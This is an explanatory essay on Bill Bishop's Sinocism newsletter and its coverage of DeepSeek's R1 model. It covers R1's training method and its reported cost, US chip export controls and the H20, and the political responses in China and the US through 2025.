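# Sinocism's coverage of DeepSeek and the Chinese frontier AI race

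## Background: Sinocism, DeepSeek's models and US chip controls

Sinocism is an email newsletter on Chinese politics and policy that Bill Bishop writes from Washington, mostly for paying subscribers. On 27 January 2025 its lead item was DeepSeek, a small AI company in Hangzhou. A week earlier DeepSeek had released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best at the time, and US technology shares were now falling. In his comments that day, Bishop assumed his readers already knew roughly how DeepSeek built its models, what they had cost, and which American chips a Chinese company could legally buy.

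### The newsletter and its paywall

Bishop is a former media executive who, according to The Rebooting Show's *Sinocism's Bill Bishop on building a solo publishing business*, "likes to make clear he's not a journalist" but a China analyst. He studied Chinese, helped CBS News cover the 1989 Tiananmen protests while studying abroad, and earned a master's degree in China studies. In 1997 he co-founded the financial news site MarketWatch. He moved to Beijing in 2005 and started a games studio there, which closed in 2009. He has also written a China column for the New York Times and a weekly China newsletter for Axios. None of this was training in machine learning or semiconductors, which shows in his tendency to quote other people on technical points.

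Bill Bishop started Sinocism as a blog in Beijing in 2011, according to the 21st Century China Center's page *Bill Bishop*. He turned it into an email newsletter in the spring of 2012 because the Chinese government had blocked the website and email could get around the block, as he explained in Sinocism's *A letter to readers*. In 2017 it became the first publication on Substack, a platform that handles payments for independent writers. Sinocism had 30,000 subscribers at the time, whom Substack described as largely diplomats, policy makers, financial professionals, journalists and academics. Bishop later invested in Substack, Press Gazette reported. A subscription now costs $20 a month or $218 a year. In *Get smarter about China*, Bishop puts the readership of his newsletters at nearly 400,000 but doesn't say how many readers pay. He also quotes a 2021 magazine article from Xinhua, China's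 state news agency, that called Sinocism a daily must-read for Western elites who follow China.

The newsletter comes out four times a week. An issue opens with a numbered summary of the day's main items, each with Bishop's comments, followed by linked and translated material from Chinese and English sources. The best commentary is often a close reading of official language. *DeepSeek deep sixes US tech stocks* (Bishop, 2025), which covers DeepSeek, also discusses a phrase that China's foreign minister used to the new US secretary of state. Beijing translated it as "hope you will act accordingly", but Bishop pointed out that the Chinese is much sharper, something like a warning to behave.

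Non-subscribers can usually read only the top of the summary. On 27 January the free text covered four items. The headline also listed China's carbon peak and a scandal over generic drugs, but only subscribers could read about those. The free text is therefore good evidence of what Bishop thought important and how he first reacted, but poor evidence of what he left out, since a qualification or contrary source may appear in the subscriber-only text. It also mixes Bishop's own views with reporting he quotes. The remark that the market's reaction "looks overblown to me" is his, while the report that DeepSeek's founder had complained to Premier Li Qiang about chip restrictions is from the Wall Street Journal.

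Bishop also shares some of his views publicly on Sharp China, a weekly podcast in which he and Andrew Sharp discuss the news. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, announced the podcast as a joint project of Stratechery and Sinocism.

### DeepSeek and High-Flyer

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm. Liang Wenfeng, who co-founded the fund in 2015, founded DeepSeek in 2023 and runs it. The fund's business explains a good deal about the lab, because high-frequency traders make money by being nanoseconds faster than the next firm, so they run their own data centres and work hard to get more speed out of their hardware. By mid-2022 High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, then the most advanced AI chips in the world, and had spent about $180 million on two data centres. Only four other companies in China,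 all large technology firms, had that many A100s, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

DeepSeek was small and obscure but well funded. Liang said in July 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

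### How V3 and R1 work

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a large language model it released in December 2024. A large language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It does this with a design called a mixture of experts, in which a small routing component picks a few of the network's many specialised blocks for each token. V3 therefore needs about an eighteenth of the arithmetic per token that a conventional model of the same size would need, though the hardware must still hold all 671 billion parameters in memory.

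Unlike V3, which answered questions more or less directly, R1 first writes out a long chain of working. DeepSeek trained it to do this mainly through reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. To train the experimental one, R1-Zero, the researchers took the base version of V3 and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program can check, but no worked solutions by humans. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, a correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The model earned a further reward for setting out its working in the required format.

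The learning step compares the model with itself. For each question the model writes 16 answers, and the algorithm, group relative policy optimization, gives each answer a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, then, ignoring the format reward, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the right answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable. It also caps the size of each step and penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the group. The older standard method needs a second neural network to estimate the expected reward. This method uses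 the group average instead, which saves a lot of computing.

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches without being shown how. But the answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in mid-argument.

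To make R1, the tidied version, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning with an extra reward for sticking to one language. It followed this with ordinary training on about 800,000 examples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems, and a last round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. The finished model scored 79.8% on the AIME, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1 and 39.2% for V3. It trailed o1 on graduate-level science questions, 71.5% to 75.7%. DeepSeek published R1's training method and its weights, which anyone can download.

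In January 2025, OpenAI said it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. CSIS thought the evidence quite strong, since DeepSeek's early models often answered that they were ChatGPT. DeepSeek's researchers later told the journal Nature's referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but that its base model was trained on web text, some of it written by AI. That alone could explain the ChatGPT answers. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, could not rule out copying, but told Scientific American (*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*) that other labs' replications suggest the training method works without it. The charge therefore looks weak for the reasoning step but remains open for the base model.

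### The $5.576 million

The figure that made DeepSeek famous is the product of two numbers. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market, and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

DeepSeek says it measured the chip hours, but the price of $2 an hour is an assumption. DeepSeek did not actually pay that rate, since the calculation prices the work as if the company had rented the chips. At $4 an hour, the estimate for the same run would be $11 million.

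R1's costs were additional. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) supplied these missing costs in its supplementary material. Nature published this peer-reviewed version in September 2025, with Liang among its authors. All the rows use the same $2 rate.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
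| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

Headlines that autumn put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, but that figure covers the last three stages of training and excludes the base model. CTV News' *China’s DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* compared it with a 2023 remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training the company's foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. Altman gave no breakdown, so it is unclear whether the two figures cover the same costs.

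DeepSeek's cost figure for V3 excludes its earlier research and its trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data, as the V3 report acknowledges. Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher, quoted this caveat in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. The figure also excludes salaries, the cost of running the finished model for users, and the preparatory experiments for R1, which DeepSeek ran on A100s with a smaller model. CSIS also lists post-training among the omissions, which is slightly wrong because the figure includes 5,000 hours of it, worth $10,000.

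*DeepSeek Debates*, by the semiconductor consultancy SemiAnalysis, estimated that the servers DeepSeek shares with High-Flyer cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate, and included around 10,000 H800s. A cluster of that size could supply V3's chip-hours in under twelve days, so the final training run could be cheap even though the company's total spending was very high. Bishop wrote on 27 January that DeepSeek had "spent a lot more than the $6 million or so figure touted by some". He was right, and DeepSeek had never claimed that the figure was its total spending.

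Whether DeepSeek used only H800s is disputed. SemiAnalysis believed that it also had about 10,000 H100s, which US law has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China, and US officials told Reuters much the same in June 2025. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. The models' design partly supports Nvidia's account, because many of DeepSeek's engineering techniques make sense only for a developer short of chip-to-chip bandwidth, which is lower on the H800 than on the H100. But the design doesn't rule out that DeepSeek also had other chips.

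### Chip controls up to January 2025

The H800 lacks fast communication between chips because of a flaw in the first American rule. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. For chips, the rule set thresholds on processing power and on interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its neighbours. The ban covered only chips that exceeded both thresholds, including the A100 and the upcoming H100.

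Officials expected Nvidia to need years to design a chip that fell below one of the thresholds. They did not know that Nvidia builds its chips with tiny electrical fuses, which it can blow after manufacture to switch off defective parts. Nvidia blew fuses on A100s to cut their interconnect speed without reducing their processing power, and sold them in China as the A800. The H800, a similarly limited version of the H100, took only minor re-engineering. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022. It did not act until October 2023, and in the meantime Nvidia sold over $9 billion of products to China, not all of them for AI.

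The update of 17 October 2023 added measures of total processing performance and performance density, which is that performance relative to chip size. Slowing a chip's interconnect no longer exempted it, so the A800 and H800 fell under the ban. According to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, BIS conceded that the original rule had let China buy chips that could train models almost as well as the best chips. DeepSeek's H800s were legal when Nvidia sold them, and the later ban did not remove chips already in data centres.

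Nvidia's next product for China was the H20, which has far less processing power but keeps fast memory. In December 2024, BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the kind that AI chips use, and added 140 Chinese entities to its trade blacklist, but the H20 stayed on sale. SemiAnalysis counted more than a million H20s made in nine months.

The last US chip rule before R1 was the AI Diffusion Rule, issued on 15 January 2025, in the final week of the Biden administration. It was meant to stop China from getting chips through third countries. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the rule's three tiers of countries. The United States and 18 partners needed no licences. Most other countries could buy chips up to a cap, or through data centres that BIS had approved in advance. BIS would refuse licences for China, Russia and North Korea by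 default. The rule also restricted China's access to the weights of the most advanced closed American models, but it did not apply to a Chinese lab releasing its own weights, as DeepSeek did five days later. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May.

### Why the H20 suits inference

The 2023 limits apply to processing power, which is the right thing to restrict for training. Inference, or running a finished model, often depends more on how fast the chip can read from memory. The model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip must fetch the relevant parameters from memory before it can compute each token.

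V3 and R1 use 37 billion parameters per token. At one byte per parameter, generating a token requires fetching 37 billion bytes, and at two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), it requires 74 billion operations. An H20 can read roughly 4 trillion bytes and perform roughly 150 trillion operations a second. If one such chip could hold the whole model, which actually needs several, fetching would take about 9 milliseconds and the arithmetic about half a millisecond, so the processor would be idle most of the time. With six times the processing power and the same memory speed, each token would still take about 9 milliseconds.

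Real services do better by handling many users at once, so one fetch serves several of them. On these numbers, the arithmetic takes as long as the fetching at about 19 users. In practice it takes more users to reach that point, because different users' tokens use different experts and each conversation has its own stored data to read. Reading a long prompt also favours a stronger processor, since the chip can work on all the prompt's tokens together. But memory speed matters more for reasoning models like R1, because they write thousands of tokens of working, one at a time, before they answer.

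Bishop called the H20 "the best inference chip on the market", which is a fair description only among the chips Nvidia could legally sell to Chinese buyers. Outside China, Nvidia was already selling the H200, which has faster memory and far more processing power. The H20 is less suited to training, where a chip processes long stretches of text at once and its processing power limits the speed. V3's training took 2.788 million GPU hours on the H800, and would take nearly 17 million on a chip with a sixth of the H800's processing power.

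## January and February 2025: the R1 shock and the official Chinese response

DeepSeek released R1 around noon on 20 January 2025. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, then went to Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in central Beijing, to give Premier Li Qiang his views on a draft government report. According to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, Liang was the only person at the meeting from a company that builds large language models.

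### Liang at the premier's symposium

The government work report is the premier's yearly account of the economy and the government's plans, which the legislature deliberates on each March. The draft first goes through several rounds of comment. Xinhua's *Li chairs symposium to hear suggestions on draft govt work report* (2025) reported that Premier Li heard from experts and businesspeople on 20 January and that government departments also had the text. On 5 February he took it to a full meeting of the State Council, China's cabinet, which Bishop (2025) covered in *Foreign leaders meet with Xi; US-China; Lu Shaye; Tesla; Modernization; DeepSeek*. An invitation to the January session is therefore a mark of standing, and probably not much of a chance to change policy. ChinaTalk's *China AI Policy Updates* described Liang's invitation as political recognition and noted that Robin Li, the head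 of the search company Baidu, had attended the equivalent meeting a year earlier.

Eight other people spoke. Wei Hongxing, who chairs the robot maker AUBO, and the engineer Chen Xuedong both work in robotics. The Communist Party secretary of Zhejiang University, where Liang studied, also spoke, as did a senior executive of the state bank ICBC, a deputy director of a leading Beijing hospital, a specialist in the preservation of ancient books, and the Olympic gymnast Zou Jingyuan. ChinaTalk lists the eighth, Zhang Hui, as dean of economics at Peking University, but Geopolitechs lists Zhang as an executive director of the Bank of China.

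CCTV, the state broadcaster, named all nine speakers on its evening news and showed Liang, who had kept out of public view until then. He was 39 and stood out as young among the grey-haired academics and officials, according to a Reuters profile that Business Recorder carried. CCTV summarized all nine speeches in a couple of sentences, reporting that the speakers thought the past year's achievements were hard-earned and offered ideas about current challenges. Xinhua's English report named no speakers and mentioned neither DeepSeek nor chips. Li spoke mostly about economic policy, but he also mentioned growing uncertainty abroad, which could include American export controls among many other things.

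The official accounts don't include what Liang told the premier, but The Wall Street Journal reported it, citing unnamed "people familiar with the meeting". Bishop (2025) quoted the report a week later in *DeepSeek deep sixes US tech stocks; Wang Yi-Rubio call*. According to the report, Liang told Li that Chinese companies were working to catch up, but that American limits on advanced chips were still a bottleneck. This is easy to believe, because Liang had complained publicly about the chip bans in July 2024, and he apparently hasn't changed his mind. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* quotes him to that effect from the minutes of a 2026 investor meeting, though DeepSeek has not confirmed that the minutes are genuine. Still, Liang had good reason to emphasize the shortage to the premier, since the state might help to fix it.

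### The market fall of 27 January

A week after the release, on Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17% to $118.58, their worst day since March 2020, according to Pakistan Today's *Nasdaq slumps on Chinese AI upstart, Nvidia loses some $600bn in value* (2025). The company lost $589 billion in market value. This was the largest one-day loss for any US company, exceeding Nvidia's own record of about $279 billion from September 2024, The Edge Singapore reported. The Nasdaq fell 3.1% and the S&P 500 fell 1.5%. Other chipmakers fell by double-digit percentages, Nusca (2025) wrote in Fortune.

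Nvidia rose about 9% the next day, according to Mok in the Stanford analysis *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. After the previous day's 17% fall, that still left the shares almost 10% below their starting price (0.83 × 1.09 ≈ 0.90), so investors had recovered less than half of their losses. President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry and also a positive development, because it promised the same results for less money.

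### Bishop's comments that day

Bishop wrote that the market's reaction looked overblown to him, though he added that he does not give investment advice. He offered no valuation to support this view, and the partial rebound is only weak evidence for it. He closed the item by asking who had expected a Chinese company "possibly popping the US AI stock bubble". The two remarks are hard to reconcile, because if American AI shares were in a bubble, a steep fall was not an overreaction.

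Bishop also judged that DeepSeek's "world class engineers" had made some very good innovations. He reported, without naming a source, that American firms such as Meta were setting up "war rooms" to work out what DeepSeek had done. He correctly stated that DeepSeek had spent far more than $6 million, but gave no figure of his own.

He then reported that DeepSeek's leaders had said several times that they were short of advanced chips. This is the best-supported claim in the item, since they said it once in a published interview and only the meeting with Li depends on anonymous sources. It is also the most important to his argument, because many investors took R1 as a sign that AI developers would need fewer advanced chips, while the company that built it said it did not have enough.

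Bishop thought releasing the models openly was "a brilliant move", and the only benefit he mentioned was geopolitical. Whatever Washington decided about export controls, he expected a wider split over AI, with the US and its close friends on one side and the rest of the world, "especially the Global South", on the other. He didn't explain how this would happen, but presumably a ministry or company in a poorer country that can download R1 for free and run it on its own machines has less reason to accept American terms for American models. Liang had similarly said that a company gains "soft power" by publishing its work. Bishop gave no date or measure for the split, so his forecast would be hard to prove wrong.

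Bishop's forecast about the H20 was much more specific. That day Nvidia had praised DeepSeek as a perfect example of "test-time scaling", which means letting a model compute for longer before it replies to get better answers. Nvidia added that inference needs large numbers of its chips. It had an obvious interest in saying so while its shares were collapsing, but the technical point was sound. Bishop took it to mean that DeepSeek's approach would increase demand for chips like the H20, and wrote that he "would not be surprised" if the Trump administration banned its export to China. Mok soon afterwards cited a Bloomberg report that officials were considering such a ban. The administration did stop H20 sales in April, though it reversed itself within months. Bishop picked out the right chip on the day of the crash, but he deserves only partial credit because "would not be surprised" could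 mean a 30% chance or a 70% chance.

### Had the controls failed, or were they too weak?

Bishop expected renewed pressure over the chip controls. He asked whether they had failed, as "industry and others" argued, or had "not been stringent enough", as he was hearing from people with a national security background. He called it an interesting debate to watch and gave no answer.

Opponents and supporters of the export controls both started from the fact that a Chinese lab with restricted hardware had nearly caught up with OpenAI. Opponents could argue that limiting chips evidently doesn't limit models, and that the controls push Chinese engineers to use chips more efficiently while American companies lose sales. Supporters could reply that DeepSeek had trained on H800s, which Nvidia sold lawfully through the gap in the 2022 rule, so R1's success was little evidence of how controls without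 that gap would work. The two sides disagree about how far DeepSeek would have got without the H800s, which nobody could know in January 2025. Liang's reported complaint to the premier helps the supporters a little, because it suggests the controls created a bottleneck, though not necessarily one large enough to justify their drawbacks.

Eight days later Bishop (2025) sounded less neutral. *US-China tariffs and export controls; Google in China trouble again* described a "triumphalist narrative campaign" that held up DeepSeek's models as a sign of the controls' failure. Bishop did not say there who was behind it. He also reported that two unlikely allies, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren, had called DeepSeek "an export control failure" in a letter to Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary. The industry was also using the word "failure",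 but the senators blamed loopholes and poor enforcement and wanted the rules tightened. Trump had nominated a trade lawyer, Jeffrey Kessler, to oversee BIS, and Bishop doubted that Kessler was the chip industry's preferred choice.

DeepSeek was already slipping down the newsletter by then. It led on 27 January but was fifth of six items on 4 February and last of eight on 6 February, as Trump's new tariffs on Chinese goods became the top story. It also slipped down the podcast's agenda. For the Lunar New Year episode, *Happy Lunar New Year and A Few Thoughts on DeepSeek*, Bishop listed as topics the company's origins, the distillation accusations, its future in China after Liang's meeting with Li, and how the US government might respond. In the hundredth episode, *The Tariff Tit-for-Tat Begins; The PRC and the Panama Canal*, released on 6 February, Bishop (2025) put tariffs first and left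 "a few more thoughts on DeepSeek" for the end, along with the reaction in Congress and the new head of BIS. The related readings included a Reuters story in which the research firm Graphika reported that Chinese state-linked accounts had hyped DeepSeek's launch before the crash. That hype may be part of the "campaign" he had in mind.

### What Chinese researchers and investors were saying

On 26 January, the day before the crash, the Chinese venture-capital firm Shixiang held a closed-door discussion of DeepSeek for dozens of AI researchers, investors and other insiders. Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated the organisers' notes for ChinaTalk in *DeepSeek*. The notes don't attribute remarks to individuals, and some points contradict each other, so they record participants' opinions rather than a consensus.

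The participants had reached Bishop's conclusion about share prices before he wrote it. Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC had already slipped on the Friday, and the notes attributed this to short-term sentiment that would not change the long-term demand for hardware. Their reason, which Bishop had not given, was that a lab that follows others needs roughly a tenth of the computing power, because the pioneer has already run the experiments that failed. If that is right, R1 showed that catching up takes relatively little computing power, but gave little indication of how much the next advance will need. The notes add that "no company has enough" compute. Investors in AI would like that to be true, but Liang repeatedly said the same about his own company.

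The participants were more trusting than American critics about DeepSeek's hardware. The head of the US data company Scale AI had claimed that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips. The notes reject this outright and suggest 10,000 old A100s and perhaps 3,000 H800s, all bought within the rules. These numbers came from public information, not inside knowledge. The low figure is possible, since V3's training run would take about 39 days on 3,000 H800s. But that doesn't prove DeepSeek had so few, and SemiAnalysis's estimate was more than three times as high.

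The participants were less impressed by the achievement than Bishop was. According to the notes, they thought R1 caught up quickly partly because the task "was not particularly difficult". They said developers hadn't moved to DeepSeek in large numbers because the leading closed models followed coding instructions better and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had special training in using software tools. They put China's lag behind the US at three to nine months, while outsiders had assumed two years. They also made a commercial argument for open models, which Bishop's item doesn't include, that customers can use an open model if it does 95% of what a closed one does and the closed one is too expensive.

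Bishop's comments centred on export controls, but participants in the Shixiang discussion said little about them. They mostly treated the restrictions as a given that left efficiency as the main way forward for Chinese labs. One suggested that when China breaks through in a technology the US has tried to block, the industry becomes fiercely competitive, and that AI might follow the same pattern. Public reaction in China was far more excitable. Feng Ji, whose studio made the video game Black Myth: Wukong, called DeepSeek an achievement that "shapes our national destiny".

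### Xi's meeting with entrepreneurs

On 17 February, four weeks after the premier's symposium, Liang shook hands with Xi Jinping at Xi's symposium with private entrepreneurs in Beijing. Li Qiang and two other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top body, also attended. It was Xi's third such symposium since 2018, according to Bishop (2025), in *Xi convenes private enterprise symposium; Wang Yi in Munich; Taiwan*. The heads of Huawei, the carmaker BYD, the animal-feed company New Hope, Will Semiconductor, the robot maker Unitree and the phone maker Xiaomi gave speeches. Liang did not, and Xinhua's *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025) did not mention him. The evidence that he attended comes from state television footage and a graphic of attendees published by a CCTV account. Guo (2025) profiled him for the state broadcaster CGTN in *Who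 are the tech giants attending symposium with President Xi?*, but misnamed his model "DeepSeek-1".

Bishop called DeepSeek's rise remarkable but had more to say about Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba. Ma had fallen out of favour after what Bishop called the "Ant debacle", involving Ma's financial company Ant, but now had a seat in the front row, which Bishop took as a clear sign of rehabilitation. He thought it was bad news for Baidu and the online retailer JD.com that their chief executives weren't invited. Baidu had lost favour since January 2024, when its chief executive, Robin Li, spoke at the premier's meeting. Liang spoke there a year later and attended the meeting with Xi the following month.

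Bishop thought the meeting "should not be needed at all". In his view, the leadership had damaged private companies' confidence and now needed those companies to revive the economy and break through "technology chokeholds". That phrase is Bishop's, and the official readout, which he translated in full as Sinocism's *Xi Jinping emphasized at the private enterprise symposium* (2025), mentions neither AI nor chips. His reading is therefore an inference, though a plausible one given who was invited. In the readout, Xi promised private firms equal access to resources and fair competition, asked entrepreneurs for a sense of national duty, and warned that companies of every kind would answer for breaking the law. Bishop was relieved that Xi did not hold up patriotic entrepreneurs by name, as he had in 2020. The men Xi named then had ended up "donating" their businesses to the state, and at least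 one of them had killed himself.

In his speech, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi that his earlier worries about China's lack of advanced chip production had eased, CSIS reported. Four weeks earlier, Liang had told the premier that chips were still a bottleneck, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources. Both men could have been sincere, but Liang is the better witness on whether Chinese labs had enough chips, because he needed to buy the best he could get, while Ren was selling Chinese AI chips.

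Bishop and Ben Thompson discussed the symposium in *Xi Jinping and China's Tech Companies*, a joint episode of Sharp China and Thompson's own podcast, Sharp Tech. They also covered the connection between DeepSeek and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, then had "an extended debate on the chip ban", its long-term consequences and whether the US could still change course. The show notes don't record who took which side. Bishop and Thompson linked to Bishop's issue on the symposium and several of Thompson's articles, including one on DeepSeek and one on an earlier US ban against the Chinese telecoms company ZTE.

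### Travel limits on AI staff

In January ChinaTalk warned that official attention could bring DeepSeek investment and government contracts, but also closer scrutiny and perhaps a "golden share", a small state holding with special powers over a company. The first burdens that journalists reported affected its staff's travel. In early March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were warning leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the US. Officials feared that travellers would give away technical secrets, or that the US would detain them and use them as leverage in negotiations. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* reported that there was no formal ban and that the warnings came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province.

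DeepSeek's own staff apparently faced stricter limits. According to NDTV, the technology publication The Information reported that High-Flyer was holding the passports of key employees, especially in research and development, so that they could not go abroad without approval, and that the government now had a direct say in who could invest in DeepSeek. The Decoder noted that it was unclear whether the company or the state had ordered the travel limits, or how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees they affected.

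Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that by May 2026 government agencies had begun to require official approval for overseas travel by top AI specialists at private firms, including Alibaba as well as DeepSeek. Employers were asking leading engineers to hand over their passports, on the grounds that their work might give them access to state or commercial secrets. According to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, this was sometimes presented as company policy and sometimes as government guidance, with little difference in practice. This ambiguity may explain why nobody could establish in 2025 who had ordered the limits at DeepSeek.

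## April 2025 to 2026: self-reliance and competition in Sinocism's account

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Communist Party, held its first study session on AI since 2018. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the leaders, and Xi Jinping then set out priorities. Bishop published a full translation of the readout, with comments, in Sinocism. After writing mostly in January about which chips Washington would let China buy, he wrote increasingly from April about which ones Beijing would let Chinese companies buy.

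### The study session

In the first passage Bishop picked out, Xi told the Politburo that China must put its resources into mastering advanced chips and basic software, and create an "independent, controllable, and collaboratively functioning" system of AI hardware and software. In Chinese policy language, "independent and controllable" means free of foreign suppliers who could cut China off or interfere.

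Bishop called this "more bad news for Nvidia in China" and good news for Huawei. He didn't explain why, but if the leadership wants a complete Chinese system, Nvidia's chips are at best a stopgap, and officials will push companies towards Huawei's Ascend chips as soon as those are good enough. Xi also listed government procurement among the policies that should support AI, which gives officials one way to do this.

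He then made the much bolder claim that the meeting was more evidence that the two countries had reached "the point of no return in building bifurcated AI systems", however far the US might retreat on export controls. Most of his January remarks were too vague to check, but this one implies that Beijing would keep moving away from American chips even if Washington relaxed the controls, which it did within three months.

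Bishop also noted that Xi wanted AI to spread through the economy much faster, and that the readout's last paragraph offered help to the Global South. He thought the offer was a smart response to the AI Diffusion Rule. Xi was offering AI as an "international public good" to countries the rule had put in the lower tiers.

The specialists who commented on the same readout in DigiChina's *Forum* disagreed about how much of it was new. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute came closest to Bishop. He thought the leadership probably saw falling behind in AI as an existential threat. He read the passage on chips as a direct response to that threat and to American policies such as the Diffusion Rule, and concluded, "game on for AI supremacy." Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how closely the readout matched the Party's earlier messages on AI. The readout didn't mention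 large language models, reasoning models or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly anything a person can. Zheng specializes in computer vision and pattern recognition, not in the kind of model DeepSeek builds. The independent researcher Kristy Loke also saw no change of strategy after DeepSeek, and expected the state to support AI companies without taking over from the market.

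Toner's observation doesn't refute Bishop, who had only called the session "more evidence". But if the message was old, the point of no return may have come well before April 2025, and we can learn little from the session about when it came.

Other contributors focused on a paragraph that Bishop translated but left out of his highlights. In it, Xi warned of "unprecedented" risks from AI and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, said the leadership had never used that word about AI risks before and seldom gave safety a whole paragraph. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thought the directives meant regulation was coming soon. Bishop's highlights make the session seem more exclusively about competition with the United States than the full readout does.

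### Free models, scarce chips and the Ascend guidance

In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere might break US law, because it presumed that Huawei had obtained some of them in violation of American export controls. On 21 May, Bishop (2025) wrote in *Anger over Ascend guidance and "AI containment"; Golden Dome; Rare Earths* that the guidance had touched on a sensitive issue for Beijing. Foreign Minister Wang Yi called it "a blatant act of unilateralism and bullying". The Chinese Commerce Ministry said that anyone who helped carry out the American measures might be violating China's law against foreign sanctions.

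Bishop pointed out that a company using Ascend chips risked breaking American law, and that if it then cooperated with American investigators, it risked breaking Chinese law. Firms inside China could ignore the US, but he thought the chips had become much riskier for anyone outside China. He also wondered whether Beijing would use the dispute to reopen the tariff truce that the two countries had just agreed to in Geneva.

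He began his explanation for the anger with DeepSeek. China now had an excellent model that it could offer for free to most of the world, which in his view "does not really care about Chinese data collection and narrative shaping". American companies were richer and had more Nvidia chips, but their models were mostly closed. He suggested that Chinese leaders might see a chance for a global version of "encircling the cities from the countryside", Mao's strategy of building Communist bases in rural areas before taking the cities. In the global version, the cities would be the United States and its close allies, and the countryside would be everyone else. Bishop had forecast the same split in January.

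He wrote that the strategy's weak point was hardware. Even if Chinese chips were decent, China couldn't make enough for its own market for the next few years, let alone for export. The strategy might fail if the US got the rest of the world used to better chips and provided better free models. He thought American officials had understood the threat, and that this partly explained why the Trump administration was dropping the Diffusion Rule and approving massive chip sales to the Middle East.

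The argument is plausible, but it conflates the influence China gains from its models with the influence it gains from its chips. DeepSeek's weights run on Nvidia chips, so China can win users abroad without exporting any Ascend chips. The shortage matters only if Beijing also wants to replace the hardware the models run on, which is what the Commerce Department was trying to prevent. Bishop may also have overstated the propaganda value of free models, which he thought might exceed that of almost any other channel China has. Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to remove the censorship, though most users presumably won't.

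### The H20 goes off sale and on again

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped exports of the H20, as Bishop had half-predicted in January. It allowed them again in July. The show notes for Sinocism's Sharp China episode *Nvidia Can Sell H20 Chips to China Again* describe the reversal as "a win-win deal for Nvidia and the PRC". Bishop and Sharp also discussed whether Beijing could use its control of rare-earth exports to get more concessions.

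In August the administration added the condition that Nvidia and its rival AMD pay the US government 15% of their proceeds from these sales. At the end of the month, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the government still had not published a regulation requiring the payment, Fortune (2025) reported.

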